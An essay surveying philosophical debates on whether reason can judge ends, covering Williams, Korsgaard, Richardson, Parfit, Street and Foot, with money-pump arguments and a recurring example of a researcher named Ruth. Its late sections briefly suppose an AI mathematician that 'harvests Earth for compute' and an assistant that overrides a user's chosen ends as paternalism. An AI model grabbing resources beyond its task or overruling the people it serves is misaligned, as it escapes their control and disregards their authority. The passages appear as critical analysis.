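Opponents can ask why correct deliberation has to start from a motivation. Williams says he sees no reason to think it could start from anything else, so opponents could still offer one. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* looks for problems within his theory, in its dependence on the idea of a rationally sound route. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* claims that readers have widely misunderstood Williams's argument, and finds weaknesses in four versions of the usual reading.

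Williams's view of deliberation is also so broad that, if even a conversion can count, it becomes harder to say what Owen could not come to want by deliberating from his present motives. Williams welcomes this vagueness. He thinks it is a problem only for people who want to call Owen irrational, since they need to say exactly which rule he has broken.

### The demand to take the means

The instrumental view, as described so far, assumes that we are required to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), points out that most philosophers find this requirement uncontroversial and do not say where its authority comes from.

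A Humean who thinks all requirements come from Ruth's ends has to explain what has gone wrong when she intends to become a doctor but not to sit the admissions test. One possible answer is that she also has the end of taking the means to her ends. But she could have this further end, see that sitting the test would serve it, and still not intend to sit the test. Adding another end would leave the same problem. And if she happened not to have the further end, the requirement to take the means to her ends would lapse, though it seems to apply to anyone with any ends at all.

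So the demand to take the means to our ends does not seem to be one of those ends, or to get its authority from them. As Finlay (2009) explains in *Against all reason?*, if one demand of reason doesn't depend on desire, Humeans need a principled ground for rejecting others, such as moral ones. Korsgaard goes further and argues that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless some ends are themselves required.

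Finlay himself denies that reason makes this demand. He says a genuine command of reason must be one that people can disobey and can reasonably be expected to obey. One version of the demand, "Do whatever is a means to something you want", is unreasonable because there may be several means, or the person may not know of any. Another, "Do whatever you believe is necessary for what you want", is also unreasonable, because it would command a man to steal a sapphire ring if he wanted to give his wife one and believed he could get it no other way.

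So Finlay lets the person either take the means or give up the end. But if an "end" is anything a person wants, this is still too harsh. Someone who believed that only the slaughter of half the world's population could bring peace would have to stop wanting peace. We could reply that an end is something a person is pursuing, but then it becomes hard to see how anyone could disobey the requirement. If Ruth is making no attempt at a step she knows she has to take now, it is unclear in what sense she is still pursuing a medical career.

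This is consistent, but it doesn't fit ordinary procrastination very well. Suppose registration for the test closes on Friday at five. Ruth has bought the books and told her friends, and she spends Friday afternoon watching television instead of registering. Finlay would have to say that by five o'clock she was no longer pursuing the end, or had lost sight of what it required. Most of us would say that she still meant to be a doctor and let herself down.

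I think the better Humean reply is to accept the requirement and point out how little it demands. It is only structural, so Ruth can meet it by giving up medicine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), even a madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button is coherent. Humeans also have a principled reason to accept this requirement without accepting one to care about strangers, because it is doubtful that someone who never took means to anything would have ends at all, while plenty of people have ends and care nothing for strangers.

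This reply means the Humean can no longer say that *every* requirement of reason comes from desire. Korsgaard would add that a requirement hardly guides Ruth if she can escape it by dropping the end whenever it becomes inconvenient. The Humean can answer that it still forbids keeping the end while refusing the means, which is all that went wrong on Friday. To get from this requirement to ends that reason requires, Korsgaard has to show that choosing an end commits Ruth to regarding it as worth pursuing. Opponents of Hume can doubt the ordinary picture too. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, holds that merely adopting a goal is not a reason for anything and does not provide one, though having worthwhile ends can affect the reasons we have.

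Hume may also not have accepted even that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard, Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram have argued that he did not, and Finlay agrees. Hume says that someone who chooses means that won't work has made a mistake about causes. He never says that someone who knows the right means and ignores them acts against reason, and he says outright that actions cannot be contrary to reason. Other scholars still read him as an instrumentalist because, they argue, reason can guide us to means without commanding us to take them.

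### Which ends the view can criticise

Some ends can still be criticized on this view. If Ruth wants to outshine her sister because she thinks their mother admires only doctors, but their mother admires nobody, even Hume would say that her desire rests on a mistake. Williams can also ask whether she has imagined what winning would be like, and whether she cares more about winning than about the bedtimes she would miss. According to his publisher's summary, Simon advised holding goals tentatively and flexibly because our powers of rational choice are so limited. Each piece of reasoning therefore starts from given ends, but those ends need not stay fixed.

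The remaining dispute is about someone who passes all these checks. Suppose Ruth has her facts right, has pictured the life vividly, knows how it will hurt her son, and still wants above all to see her sister humiliated. Williams would let us call her cruel and say things would go better if she were different. But if nothing else she cares about counts against this goal, he thinks calling her irrational is "bluff".

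## Can reasoning improve ends by making them definite and consistent?

Bernard Williams allowed that deliberation can change what a person cares about, as long as it starts from something she already cares about. Many philosophers who think we can reason about ends claim little more than that. They say a person can examine each of her ends in light of the others, make the vague ones definite, and finish with a better set.

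Kolnai (1962), in *Deliberation is of Ends*, went further. His title contradicts Aristotle's sentence, and he thought that choosing means to a settled end is a technical matter and hardly deliberation. Suppose Ruth is going to visit her mother, two hundred miles away, and cares only about when she arrives. She can choose a train from a timetable. But if her sister has offered to drive and wants to talk on the way, Ruth has to choose between the train and the car by deciding how much an afternoon with her sister matters to her, which is a question about ends.

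Defenders of Aristotle can reply that she is still looking for means, only to several ends at once. They would be right if she already knew how much each end mattered, because she could then calculate the answer, as she did with the expected utility of medical school. But usually she doesn't know, and she discovers how much she cares about her sister partly by thinking about the drive.

Even if Kolnai is right that we deliberate about ends, we might do it badly. Someone could weigh her ends every night and still decide according to her mood. The American philosopher Henry Richardson treats this as a separate problem in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his 1994 book, and his answer is the most developed version of the middle position.

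### Specifying an end

Richardson argues in *Practical reasoning about final ends* that we can determine even our final ends rationally. *Ends in deliberation* (Richardson, 1994) discusses three obstacles. First, ends might only frame our deliberation and not be its subject. Second, a person has many ends that conflict, and "which should cede place" is a serious question. Third, some ends regulate or override others, so we need to know where these higher ends get their standing.

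Richardson's answer relies on specifying ends, which means adding relevant detail about who, what, when, where, how or why, so that whatever achieves the new version also achieves the old one. For example, "look after sick people" might become "nurse elderly patients in this town". Wiggins thought Aristotle's deliberator did much the same, but Richardson says more about what makes one specification better than another.

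In his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. He answers that she should choose the specification that makes all her ends fit together best. She may not have a list of her ends, so trained perception helps her notice which ones a situation affects.

Suppose Ruth decides against medical school and joins a group at her hospital that studies why a treatment for leukaemia stops working in some patients. She has a five-year-old son, and she wants to be a good mother and to do excellent research, each for its own sake. By November she is missing his bedtime four nights out of five. She feels she is failing at something, but both ends are so vague that she can't say whether they really conflict.

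She makes her ends definite by copying the people nearest to her. Her mother was at home every evening, so she takes being a good mother to mean doing the same. Her supervisor judges people by who publishes first, so she takes excellent research to mean publishing first. The two ends now plainly conflict, because someone has to check the group's cell cultures at seven every evening, a missed check sets the group back a day against its rivals, and her son goes to bed at half past seven.

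"At home every evening" doesn't match her judgments about particular days. Last Tuesday she was at home, but she had her laptop open and her son gave up halfway through telling her something. On Saturday they spent the morning looking at boats on the canal. She also cares about keeping her word, and he minds a broken promise far more than an absence he knew about. So she revises the specification. Being a good mother to him now means giving him her full attention at times he can count on, and coming whenever he is ill or frightened. This version explains why Saturday went well and Tuesday didn't, and it fits her wish to be reliable.

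She then reconsiders "publishing first", which was mostly her supervisor's idea. The work she is proudest of took eighteen months, with nobody racing her for it, and showed that a standard blood test gives false results in warm rooms. She joined the group because of the patients, and a quick wrong answer doesn't help them. So she now takes excellent research to mean careful work on a question that matters to patients, with results that others can trust. The cultures still need checking at seven, but a colleague who likes late starts agrees to do it on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so her son can count on her at bedtime on those days. The rota is an instrumental means, and she could look for it only after working out what she needed it for.

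In March her supervisor asks her to lead a trial that would take up every evening for eight months. She could make her ends consistent by deciding that a good mother teaches her son independence by hardly ever seeing him, but she can't recognise this as what she cared about in November. It would be a new end with the old name, so she has to put one of her ends before the other. If she turns the trial down, she loses a chance that may not come again, but she can still do careful work on the same question. If she accepts, she breaks a promise to her son during a year of his childhood that she can't have back. She turns it down and is sorry about it for months.

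Ruth has kept her two vague ends and twice changed her mind about what they involve. She can give a reason for each change, such as how Tuesday went or what a wrong answer would do to patients. Richardson does not think there could be a formal procedure for this. Eugene Garver, reviewing the book, quotes him as saying that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own".

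Williams could accept all of Ruth's steps, because each begins from something she already wants. Richardson differs from him mainly in treating those steps as reasoning about the end itself. He also thinks the method extends to ends valued solely for their own sake, and in the dissertation he tries to show this with both an Aristotelian and a Kantian account of such ends.

### What consistency can rule out

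Decision theorists usually require something weaker than ends that fit together, but they can state exactly what they require. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends such conditions by describing how a person who violates them may end up paying for something he could have kept for free.

A dean in 1955 has three contracts on his desk:

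| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first has a grander title and pays only a little less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He has A again and has lost $60.

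A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this by stopping at C, because he can see that if he accepts B he will then pay for A. But the dean can change the order of the offers and explain them all in advance. The candidate may first pay $20 to settle on A. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in place of A, and if he refuses B, the dean will offer him C in place of A. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A for nothing.

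The candidate works backwards. At the last offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the middle offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, so he would take B. His choice now is therefore between B and A with $20 less, and he prefers A to B by more than $20. So he pays for a contract he already had, even though he knew what the dean was doing.

A sensible person might have any of his three preferences. They are irrational only in combination, and he can break the cycle by changing any one of them. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls expected utility theory a "structural requirement" and derives a version of it from four axioms. It gives money-pump arguments for three of these, including transitivity, and something close to one for the fourth, continuity. None of the axioms refers to salaries, titles or anything else a person might want, so a man whose greatest wish is to ruin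 his neighbour can satisfy all four.

The charge of inconsistency does, however, depend on a judgment about ends. The candidate might say that being a full professor after turning down $6,000 is a different outcome from being one after turning down $5,500, because only the first would make him feel foolish. If we count these as two outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. Anyone could explain away any inconsistency this way, so *Money-Pump Arguments* treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. So we need a view about which differences a rational person may care about before we can accuse anyone of inconsistency, and transitivity doesn't supply one.

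### Nozick's further conditions

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), hoped to get further than Hume by adding to these conditions. He proposed 23 in all, many of which hold only when other things are equal. One is that a rational person prefers to have whatever she needs to be able to make choices, unless she has a particular reason not to. On this view, preferring to be dead for no reason is irrational, but preferring death to unbearable pain may not be. Another is that a person should not have a goal she knows she cannot reach from her present situation, though she may still wish for it.

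Nozick also included preferences about one's own preferences. Suppose Ruth would rather beat her sister than be close to her, but would prefer not to have that preference. Her preferences can be transitive and still conflict with what she wants them to be. A related test is whether someone still wants to keep a preference after learning where it came from. If Ruth learned that she wants to win only because her parents read out the marks at dinner, and she then wanted to be rid of the wish, that would count against it.

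Unlike transitivity, these conditions can be used to criticize a single end, by comparing it with something else about the person, such as her ability to choose or her wishes about herself. But a critic can ask why being able to choose should matter to someone who wants only that end. And if Ruth wants to win but wishes she didn't want to, she can resolve the conflict either by losing the desire or by ceasing to mind it.

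A desire can be a better guide than the wish not to have it. A boy who loves dancing may wish he didn't because his father laughs at male dancers, but his love of dancing is probably the better guide. It is also hard to tell a preference about one's preferences from a belief about what would be good. A smoker who says she would rather not want cigarettes may mean only that she thinks smoking is bad for her.

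### Dewey's burning houses

John Dewey, another American philosopher, thought the trouble began with separating ends from means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he uses a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and people who touch the carcasses lick their fingers and enjoy the taste. From then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey points out that if we judge ends without considering the means, these people did nothing absurd, since they got the pork they wanted. We see the absurdity only when we consider the pork together with the houses destroyed to get it.

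According to Dewey, people form an aim, or "end-in-view", when something is wrong or missing. The aim is a plan for fixing it, so they can test the aim by acting on it and seeing whether it works and what else it causes. Whatever they achieve also becomes a condition for what they do next. For example, Ruth's paper on the blood test ends eighteen months of work, and the following week she uses it to ask for a better microscope. Dewey therefore describes a continuum of ends and means, in which nothing is only an end.

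This partly answers the worry that people who disagree about ends, unlike people who disagree about a blood sample, have nothing to look at. They can look at what happens when someone pursues the end. But the villagers will count a burned house as a loss only if they care about houses. A Humean can say that Dewey is still testing one desire against others. Dewey could agree, and add that scientists also rely on some beliefs while they test others.

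### Practices instead of goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay about AI alignment, begins by claiming that rational people don't have goals. According to the essay, their actions are rational because they fit into practices, such as mathematics, friendship or a craft. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, resources and standards for judging actions, in which doing well now tends to lead to doing well later.

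The main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao says that mathematics can be good in many ways, such as having an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear explanation. The very best work is also part of a larger story, because it builds on earlier good mathematics and leads to more. Tao has noticed that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in the others. He tentatively suggests that a single notion of quality may underlie them all.

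According to the essay, we don't have to choose between valuing an elegant proof for its own sake and valuing it for the theorems it will lead to, because a proof's tendency to lead to more good mathematics is part of what makes it excellent. The essay compares an action in a practice to a note in a melody. Tao adds that mathematicians should continually update and debate what counts as good work in their field. In doing so, they revise the standard they are working by, as Ruth did with her standard for excellent research.

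Suppose we learn that freedom reliably brings comfort, health and long life. The essay treats this as evidence that freedom is worth having for itself, because it belongs to a group of goods that support one another. Someone looking for a short list of final ends may instead conclude that freedom is only a means to the other goods. The essay's way of assessing ends resembles Richardson's idea of fit, but with particular emphasis on ends that help to bring one another about.

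Its formula for acting within a practice is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician wants there to be more good mathematics, but she tries to bring this about by doing good mathematics and not by bribing referees. Someone who cares about honesty tries to make other people honest, but not by lying to them. For such qualities the essay suggests a rule that adds two scores:

Value of an action = *f*(how *x*-ing the action is) + *g*(how *x*-ing the agent's later actions will be in total)

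Both scores have a maximum, and the maximum for *g* is lower. Suppose *f* cannot exceed 10 and *g* cannot exceed 3. A frank answer with little effect on the future might score 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly guarded answer that makes it much easier to be frank later might score 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent would prefer it. But a lie that scored 1 on *f* could not total more than 1 + 3 = 4, however much honesty it led to later. An agent that maximised total honesty would tell the lie if the later gain were large enough.

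The essay's opening claim is stronger than its argument. According to one of its own footnotes, we can still describe such an agent as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. Mathematicians also plainly act for something, even if it is only to do mathematics well. The essay does show that, for many ends, the way a person pursues them is part of what she is after. Describing such an end only as a result to bring about leaves out some of its constitutive means.

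The formula also works only where doing *x* well usually leads to more *x*. The essay gives an exception, in which a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to research mathematics if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. It is also unclear which actions count as part of a practice. A mathematician writing a proof may have to pick up a pen, take a bus to her office or buy amphetamines. An AI mathematician that searches the web for papers or "harvests Earth for compute" raises the same problem. The essay suggests that mathematics may have natural limits that exclude harvesting Earth, but it relies on general virtues such as kindness and honesty to stop one practice from damaging everything outside it.

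### Which end should give way?

In an example from *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality*, someone realises that he can't both swim in a race and watch a soccer match at the same time. Giving up either would make his ends consistent, so he can't choose between them on grounds of consistency. The same was true of Ruth in March, since she could have made her ends consistent by accepting the trial and giving up the bedtimes.

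Richardson can reply that fit is a matter of degree, so one consistent set of ends may fit together better than another. In *Deliberative Coherence* (1996), Millgram and the philosopher Paul Thagard describe a computer program they wrote to measure how well plans and goals cohere. Some invented numbers show the basic idea. Suppose keeping the bedtimes supports Ruth's wish to keep her word with strength 3 and her wish for a happy home with strength 2. Leading the trial supports her curiosity with strength 2 and her concern for patients with strength 1. Then the set with the bedtimes scores 5, and the set with the trial scores 3.

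But someone has to supply the numbers, and a more ambitious woman might reverse them without making a mistake. Richardson denies that rational choice requires us to measure all values on one scale. In his view, Ruth can often remove a conflict by specifying her ends better, without first deciding which matters more. Where she can't, as in March, her other ends may still favour one side. If they don't, reasoning has narrowed her options and she has to choose among those left. Reasoning about what to believe has a similar limit, since the evidence sometimes supports two theories equally well.

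Another difficulty is that the most coherent set of goals may change radically after even a minor change in circumstances, as *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns. If Ruth's colleague moves away in April and her son starts swimming lessons in May, she might have to respecify both her ends each time and so finish neither the research nor the swimming costume she promised to sew. She therefore needs her ends to be somewhat stable as well as coherent, and may reasonably keep an end for a while after a slightly better arrangement appears.

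### Coherent and terrible

A man might belong to a family that has been feuding with another for three generations. His friends, his sense of honour and the songs he knows all come from the feud. He has worked out exactly what avenging his brother would involve, and it conflicts with nothing else he wants. He also promotes the feud by feuding, since each killing succeeds by the feud's standards and leads to the next. *After Orthogonality* accepts that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves too.

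One reply is that coherence is only a structural requirement and was never supposed to make an end good. This is reasonable, but it means that Ruth's revisions improved her ends only if they were fairly decent to begin with.

A more hopeful reply is that hardly anyone is as consistent as this man seems. He probably loves his sons and does not want to bury them, and he may admire courage even in the other family. Millgram, in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, recalls Nietzsche's idea that every value ends up overcoming itself, as when people thoroughly trained in intellectual honesty begin to question that training. Millgram leaves open how much criticism from within can achieve. It may achieve a great deal with the feuding man if he loves his sons, but if he would gladly lose them for the feud, there is no conflict in his values for it to expose.

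Richardson could also appeal to trained perception, which plays a role something like observation in science. A novel can be consistent and still be false, and we find that out by looking at the world. Ruth noticed her son's face when he stopped talking about the pigeon, and this counted against her idea of a good mother. But the feud has trained the man's perception too. When he looks at a boy from the other family, he sees a future enemy, which fits everything else he believes and wants.

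## Are some ends irrational, or required, whatever one happens to want?

Defenders of substantive rationality think we can fault the feuding man's end even if it conflicts with nothing else he wants. In their view, some things are worth wanting and others are not, and he is mistaken about which.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit defends a view of this kind against Hume, who thought a desire could not be contrary to reason because it could not be false. Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing. A desire can therefore be irrational in a simpler way, by giving the person no reason to act on it. He uses "irrational" to mean only "open to rational criticism", which comes in degrees, so he does not mean that everyone with such a desire is mad.

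In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) argues that reasons come from the facts that make something worth doing, rather than from our desires. Ruth's reason for sitting with the frightened old man on the ward is that he is frightened. That is also her reason for wanting to sit with him, and she would have it even if she didn't want to. On this account, a reason is stronger the more the thing is worth doing, and a strong desire for something worthless adds little to the reason for pursuing it.

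### Indifference to Tuesdays

Parfit doesn't consider most odd desires irrational. Some people love cold showers and others can't bear the squeak of chalk, and neither group is making a mistake. He even calls wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". He thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible when people choose between pains.

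He imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit's argument runs:

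1. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
2. The fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. So his preference is irrational, although it rests on no false belief.

Nobody is like this, so Parfit adds cases closer to ordinary life. One man cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months than two weeks in eleven months. Another gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his house and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further. Many people care more about the near future and about their neighbours, but these two men draw an arbitrary line.

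The argument does not apply to the feuding man. Parfit says that someone who cares about nobody else is deplorable but may not be irrational. His theory allows for the claim that reason requires us to care about other people's needs, but he leaves open whether it does.

### Street's eccentric

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts. She calls people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly "ideally coherent eccentrics". Besides the Tuesday man, they include a Caligula who lives to torture people and has no conflicting wish. Her position comes to this:

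1. A person is mistaken about his reasons only if he has the facts wrong or fails to follow through on his own values.
2. An ideally coherent eccentric does neither.
3. So he may be strange, and even horrifying, but he is not mistaken.

Street thinks the Tuesday man seems irrational largely because we imagine him too vaguely. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that rejects her conclusion, describes the two ways she fills in the details.

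Suppose his concern returns at midnight, as in Parfit's description. On Monday he books the agonising operation to avoid a headache on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he does all he can to cancel it. His preferences on the two days conflict, almost as if someone else took over his body once a week. Perhaps, then, he disturbs us because he is cruel to a person who objects, and he need not have reasoned badly.

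Suppose instead that he is also indifferent to the pain on the day itself. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that an odd evolutionary history has left him detached from pain at regular intervals, which happen to fall on Tuesdays. He feels the surgeon's knife without distress, roughly as a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals. It then seems sensible for him to book the operation for a Tuesday.

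The blog post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as anyone would. The post then imagines a machine that can give him either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. For the Tuesday option, the machine first convinces him that it is Wednesday, so his detachment doesn't help. Choosing Wednesday would show that he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, while choosing Tuesday would no longer look reasonable.

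This is a good reason not to rely on Indy. But Street could say that a man who picks Tuesday is still coherent, and that we are only repeating how odd we find him. The post itself says he seems irrational "intuitively". Each side then has an intuition and a premise that the other rejects.

To turn his intuition into an argument, Parfit has to explain why a date can't be a reason. Hauke, in *Against Subjectivism*, suggests that rational people treat like cases alike, and pain on a Tuesday feels like pain on any other day. By that standard the Tuesday man is irrational, but someone who didn't care about any future pain would not be, since he treats every day alike. Hauke answers that this person is irrational too, only more consistently, because he fails to respond to pain as it merits, which may be true but is the claim Street denies.

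Parfit also needs to show that our reaction to the Tuesday man is evidence of reasons independent of what anyone values. In an earlier paper, Street argued that natural selection has shaped our judgments about value. Animals that didn't care about next week's injuries would have left few descendants, so we would find the Tuesday man crazy whether or not such reasons existed.

Street, too, has to defend her first premise, which is a theory about reasons that no story about an eccentric can establish. She must also explain why failing to follow through on one's own values is a mistake. Humeans have much the same difficulty explaining why people should take the means to their ends. If the standard of following through on one's values applies to people whether or not they want it to, she has to show that no other standard does.

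### Future agony

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned from strange preferences to a reason that he thought nobody could deny. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls this the Agony Argument. "Subjectivism" here means any theory on which a person's reasons depend on what he wants or would want. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument is:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony in the future, whatever they now want.
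2. According to subjectivism, a person has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve a desire he has now, or would have now after informed deliberation.
3. Someone could know all the facts, deliberate well and still have no such desire.
4. So subjectivism implies that this person has no reason to avoid future agony.
5. So subjectivism is false.

Many subjectivists are willing to say that a heartless man has no reason to be kind. As Sobel points out, it is much harder to say that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

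Sobel accepts the first premise and attacks the second. Parfit himself thinks that agony is bad only because the person intensely dislikes the sensation, and that we have no reason to like or dislike sensations in themselves. So his own account of why agony is bad already depends largely on an attitude. Sobel adds that a subjectivist should trust this kind of attitude, because Ruth can't be badly misinformed about the toothache she has now, as she might be about what being a surgeon is like.

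Parfit's best answer is that subjectivists can count only present desires, and Ruth doesn't yet dislike next month's toothache. Sobel thinks this definition of subjectivism is too narrow. A subjectivist could count the dislike Ruth will have when the toothache happens, and the reason would then come from her own attitudes. That seems enough to answer Parfit's argument, but unlike Bernard Williams's theory, this version of subjectivism no longer starts from what she cares about now. Its defenders would also have to explain why her own future dislikes give her a reason today when her neighbour's do not.

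### From choosing an end to valuing the chooser

Christine Korsgaard looks for a required end in the act of choosing. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and her earlier work on Kant, she argues roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who chooses an end for a reason treats it as worth pursuing.
2. Ends are not worth pursuing in themselves, and merely wanting them doesn't make them so.
3. So the chooser must treat her own rational choice as what gives her ends their worth.
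4. So she must value her own capacity to choose ends, which Kant called "humanity".
5. Everyone else's capacity has the same standing, so she must value theirs too.

If this argument works, it applies to anyone who chooses anything. When Ruth decides that medicine is worth six years, she would be committing herself to valuing patients as people with ends of their own, and the feuding man would likewise be committing himself to valuing the boy he intends to shoot.

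G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, described a Mafioso who lives sincerely by a code of strength and honour. If obligations come from the identity a person endorses, he seems to have an obligation to kill. Korsgaard granted that in a sense he does, but said that if he reflected far enough he would see that his identity conflicts with the value of humanity. Her reply therefore depends on the five steps.

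Critics object to different steps. A realist like Parfit denies step 2, since he thinks healing is worth choosing because illness makes people suffer. Rae Langton questions the move from step 3 to step 4, because something can confer value without having it, just as a registrar can marry couples while being single. Others object at step 5. Ruth might value her capacity to choose because it is hers, much as she values her own son without having to value every child equally. Korsgaard replies that reasons can't be private in this way, any more than a language can, but this claim needs further argument, and few of her critics accept it.

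David Enoch raised a more general doubt in 2006. Even if being an agent commits a person to valuing humanity, he could ask why he should be an agent rather than something very similar that lacks the commitment. Korsgaard can say that he has no such option, because deciding to stop being an agent would itself be a choice. Enoch answers that having no way out doesn't give him a reason to honor the commitment, just as being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well.

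### What makes a human life go well

Aristotelians start from the kind of creature we are. Sparks and Wright explain that, for Aristotle, virtues are the states that enable a thing to perform its characteristic function well. In good conditions, the human good consists in performing the human function well.

Philippa Foot gave this idea a modern form in *Natural Goodness* (2001). A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt has a defect, as does an oak with feeble roots. Human beings depend on trust and on one another's help, so a person who sees no reason to keep a promise has a defect of will. On this view, the feuding man lacks much of what people need to live well, including neighbours he can trust and children who are likely to grow up, whether or not he misses it.

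John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It can ask why it should join the hunt when it could lie in the grass and eat what the others catch. The fact that wolves need to hunt together doesn't answer its question. The feuding man can likewise agree that human beings generally need peace and ask what that has to do with him. He might add that human beings have also feuded for as long as anyone can tell. The Aristotelian can reply that feuding is no part of living well only by judging which parts of our nature matter, and biology alone doesn't settle that.

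The theory's answers also vary by species. A tiger isn't defective because it hunts alone, and an intelligent species descended from tigers might have little reason to cooperate. If every member of Indy's species were calm on Tuesdays, his indifference might be a sign of health. exapologist (2013), in *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, welcomes a similar result and ties basic reasons to a species, because "that's just how we're made". A reader commenting on that post mentions intelligent aliens who hunt humans for sport, and finds it implausible that whether they are morally good depends on anyone's attitudes. An Aristotelian could reply that the aliens may be living well by their own standard and that we have every reason to stop them.

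### Ebenezer's money

A machine has no life of this kind to go well or badly, or at least none like ours. Sparks and Wright therefore use the human good as the standard for what an AI assistant should aim at. Their test case is Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects everything else, including his friends. His choices are perfectly consistent, and he isn't deluded about what he wants.

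An assistant built on the economic model would check carefully that Ebenezer really prefers money to everything else, then help him get more. An Aristotelian assistant would conclude that he has the wrong end. It would take his true objective to be wealth, meaning the right amount of money, handled in the right way and compatible with the rest of a good life. Sparks and Wright admit that it is odd to call this his objective when he plainly prefers something else. It would be clearer to say that it ought to be his objective.

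In their conference paper *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) say that a machine that pursues pointless ends by sophisticated and efficient means "isn't really an intelligent machine", even if people want those ends. They want machines that can judge for themselves which ends are good.

The claim that such a machine is not intelligent is better understood as a proposal about how to use the word than as a discovery about intelligence, and accepting it would not make the machine any less dangerous. A discovery would have to reveal something about the machine that we had missed, as zoologists discovered that whales are not fish by finding lungs and warm blood. A comparable finding might be that nothing can become very good at choosing means without also becoming good at judging ends, but Wright and Sparks don't argue for that.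 They and Stuart Russell could agree on everything the machine does and can do, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

The proposal may still be a good one, because researchers try to build what they call intelligent. Wright and Sparks want them to stop counting it as progress when a machine gets better at pursuing pointless ends. But they deny intelligence to any machine that "doesn't do what there is good normative reason to do", which is too strict. In an example of Parfit's, a man jumps into a canal because he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. A machine with a faulty smoke alarm might make the same mistake without being stupid. Wright and Sparks avoid the problem when they instead describe machines that reflect on reasons and respond to them appropriately.

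The Ebenezer paper takes seriously the worry that such an assistant would be paternalistic. Sparks and Wright distinguish working out what a person's objectives are from helping him achieve them. They suggest that Ebenezer might have complete authority over how the assistant interprets his objectives without having a right to its help. They also argue that a machine could never simply overrule us and would have to keep learning from us, because only people with courage or compassion know in detail what those virtues require, and only human beings can have human virtues.

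Sparks and Wright accept that this does not fully answer the worry. Perhaps Ebenezer has a right to be wrong about his own life as long as he harms no one else. Citizens of a free society also disagree reasonably about what a good life is, so it seems unfair to build one answer into everybody's assistant. Sparks and Wright allow that a thinner standard might be enough, such as John Stuart Mill's, on which an assistant would defer to people except where they would harm others. But by that standard the assistant should leave Ebenezer to his money, and their example was meant to make us doubt that it should.

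Ebenezer may still be wrong about money, because he can be mistaken about how to live even if no person or machine is entitled to correct him.

### Truth, discovery and motive

People who say that reason can judge ends may be making any of three claims:

- Some judgments about ends are true, whatever the person judging happens to want.
- Reasoning can discover which ones are true.
- Whoever discovers them will be moved to act on them.

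Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, as Aristotle does on Jessica Moss's reading, where he relies on upbringing more than argument. Street's point about evolution also bears mainly on the second claim, since she asks how we could have come to track such truths if they exist. Hume's argument about motivation targets the third claim and does not affect the first.

The first claim may also matter less than it seems. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, accepts that norms are real but calls this kind of realism "cheap", and says the underlying problem is more about action than truth. Suppose people in one valley use "ought" for whatever reduces suffering, and people in the next use it for whatever upholds family honour. Both groups may say true things when they use the word in their own way. But a boy who grew up on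 the border and understands both uses still has to decide whether to take up a gun for his family's honour.

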